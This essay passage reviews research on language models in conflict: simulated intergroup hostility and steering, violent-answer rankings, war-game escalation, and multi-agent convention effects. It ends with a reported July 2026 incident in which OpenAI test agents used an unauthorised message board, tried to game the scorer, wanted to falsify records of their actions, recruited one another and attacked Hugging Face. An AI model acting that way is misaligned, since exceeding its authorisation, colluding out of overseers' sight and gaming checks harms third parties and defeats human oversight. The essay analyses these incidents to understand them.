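Most language models have no separate planner like Cicero's, and what they do in a conflict depends heavily on the character they are instructed to play. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) built a virtual town similar to Smallville, with 25 characters in two groups. A language model decided what each character did and said over three simulated days.

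Throughout the simulation, the software told the characters how they felt about the other group. In one version, they felt a *realistic threat*, to their safety and resources. In another, they felt a *symbolic threat*, to their values and traditions. In a third they felt both threats, and in a fourth they felt neither.

Both threats led to more hostile acts, but the threat to the characters' safety had about twice the effect of the threat to their traditions (regression coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). When the characters already feared for their safety, the threat to their traditions added almost nothing. Hateful talk didn't predict hostile acts in the following hour, but friendly or neutral contact between the groups, which nobody had programmed, predicted fewer of them.

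The team also looked for these states in the network's internal activity. They extracted a direction for hostility, much as Anthropic's researchers did for "evil", and steered the model along it in new encounters. Steering raised the average hostility of its replies from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Statements about either threat also shifted the network's activity in this direction. The symbolic threat shifted it further (6.4 standard deviations from the no-threat condition, compared with 3.9 for the realistic threat), even though it led to fewer hostile acts in the town. The size of the internal shift is therefore a poor predictor of how much hostile behaviour will follow.

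The model was playing characters to whom Abdurahman and colleagues had assigned personalities, groups and fears. The researchers chose models from the French company Mistral because assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. They also treat the characters' behaviour as a source of hypotheses about people, so each hostile act was also a kind of forecast. They leave comparing this behaviour with field records of real conflicts to later research.

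The comparison between the frightened and unthreatened characters is the most useful one for step 4. The same network, with the same knowledge of human conflict, controlled both, yet the unthreatened characters stayed mostly neutral and cooperative. A few sentences about fear were enough to change that, which supports "easily made disposed" for a model with little training against hostility. The study didn't test how the model behaves without a character to play.

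### Violent answers that models rank highly but rarely write

In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) claim that the models' polite answers hide violent tendencies. They tested six models on ten everyday conflicts from a questionnaire that researchers had developed from interviews with offenders and other people in Canada. They told each model to put itself in the situation and answer as a person of a certain race and age from a certain American county.

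When the models had to choose from ten actions, ranging from ignoring the provocation to hitting the other person, they consistently chose the most passive. Myers and Gao then calculated the probability each model assigned to prepared pacifist, non-violent and violent answers. They could do this for only five models, because OpenAI doesn't provide the necessary probabilities for GPT-4o-mini. A 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave the violent answer the highest probability in 77% of cases, compared with 51% for Mistral-7B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. Myers and Gao conclude that the models camouflage their violent tendencies.

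The ranking is weak evidence for that. A model might give a violent sentence a probability of one in a billion and a pacifist sentence one in ten billion, perhaps because the pacifist sentence is longer or more oddly phrased. The violent sentence ranks higher, but the model will almost never write either. The test compares the probabilities of particular sentences and, unlike the work of Abdurahman and colleagues, doesn't examine the network's internal activity.

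The models were also answering as a character, so a high probability for the violent answer might simply be a good prediction if many people in that character's position would throw a punch. But the models predicted the effect of age poorly. They generally treated 15-year-olds as less violent than people of 25 or 35, whereas criminologists find that adolescents are more prone to violence. Myers and Gao suspect that the models gave cautious answers in case a real teenager was asking. If so, this is another case in which a model's own tendencies distort its predictions, as in the coin-toss experiment with Claude.

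### War games and groups of agents

In a 2024 war-game study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models make decisions for eight imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts at times, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. A base version of GPT-4 took the most extreme actions more often than the post-trained models did, which suggests that post-training restrained the others. But each model was acting for a country whose history and aims the researchers had written, so its choices could reflect either its own readiness to escalate or its prediction of how such a government would act. The models are also several generations old.

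Another difficulty is that agents may behave differently in groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using a game that involves no conflict. Two agents at a time each choose one of two words, and both gain points if they choose the same one. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. Groups usually settle on a single word, even though no agent has a reason to care what the whole group does.

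Groups of agents can settle on a different word from the one the agents preferred at the start. For the pair "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent with no memory favoured "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because an agent's first choice and its response to later successes and failures can favour different words. Larger groups had more predictable results, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

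Flint and colleagues call this "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. Choosing a word is also very different from joining a raid. The result still matters for step 4, because developers who measure one agent's tendencies may wrongly predict how a thousand copies of it would behave together.

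### The attack on Hugging Face

In all these studies, the researchers set up the game or conflict themselves. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on a real company that nobody had asked them to attack.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI intended each to work alone. Flaws in the test made some of their tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents began communicating through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt,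 the critic of the simulator view.

METR found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI had earlier said that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its answer and to reject any that had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents attacked a company partly because they had wrongly predicted how the scorer would behave.

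Participation was far higher than in the Nyangatom raids. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

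The agents also organised themselves. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin those agents' chances of passing.

OpenAI had given these agents the goal of passing the test, but they chose the means themselves. No one had told them to play raiders or predict what raiders would do. Of the cases here, this is the clearest evidence of a disposition to join a harmful group action. However, the conditions were unusual, because the agents already had instructions to break into software and many had no honest way to succeed.

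### Imitating people or pursuing rewards

One of two plausible explanations is that the agents were imitating human groups. They recruited others, appealed to commitment and made sacrifices for the collective, all of which are common in human writing. Sornette and colleagues argue that models learn coercive patterns from text. They would expect such behaviour when a model faces high stakes and has no way out, and an impossible task meets both conditions.

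The other explanation is reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to satisfy whatever program assigns the reward. This fits the agents' aim better, because human raiders want goods such as cattle, and few stories describe people attacking a company to find out how their work is scored. METR noticed that agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests that agents may have learned this in reinforcement learning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on their reasoning. OpenAI has also said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If cooperation on those boards helped agents earn rewards, training may have strengthened it.

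Either explanation fits the sacrifices. They look like loyalty, but recruiters told some agents that they had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject their answers anyway.

Reinforcement learning probably explains most of the agents' interest in the scorer, and human writing probably explains much of the way they organised. Cicero's planner also combined imitation and reward, but its designers set the balance themselves through λ. Nobody has measured the balance in OpenAI's agents.

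METR's investigation can't settle the question, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The reasoning written in a transcript may also leave out what caused the agent's behaviour.

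OpenAI could help tell the explanations apart by running the same test, with the same message board and impossible tasks, on a version of the model from before reinforcement learning. If that version was capable enough to carry out the attacks, and recruited others and joined in as readily, imitation would be the better explanation. Testing the four-step argument would also require measuring how well each version predicts human conflict, which METR's investigation did not cover.
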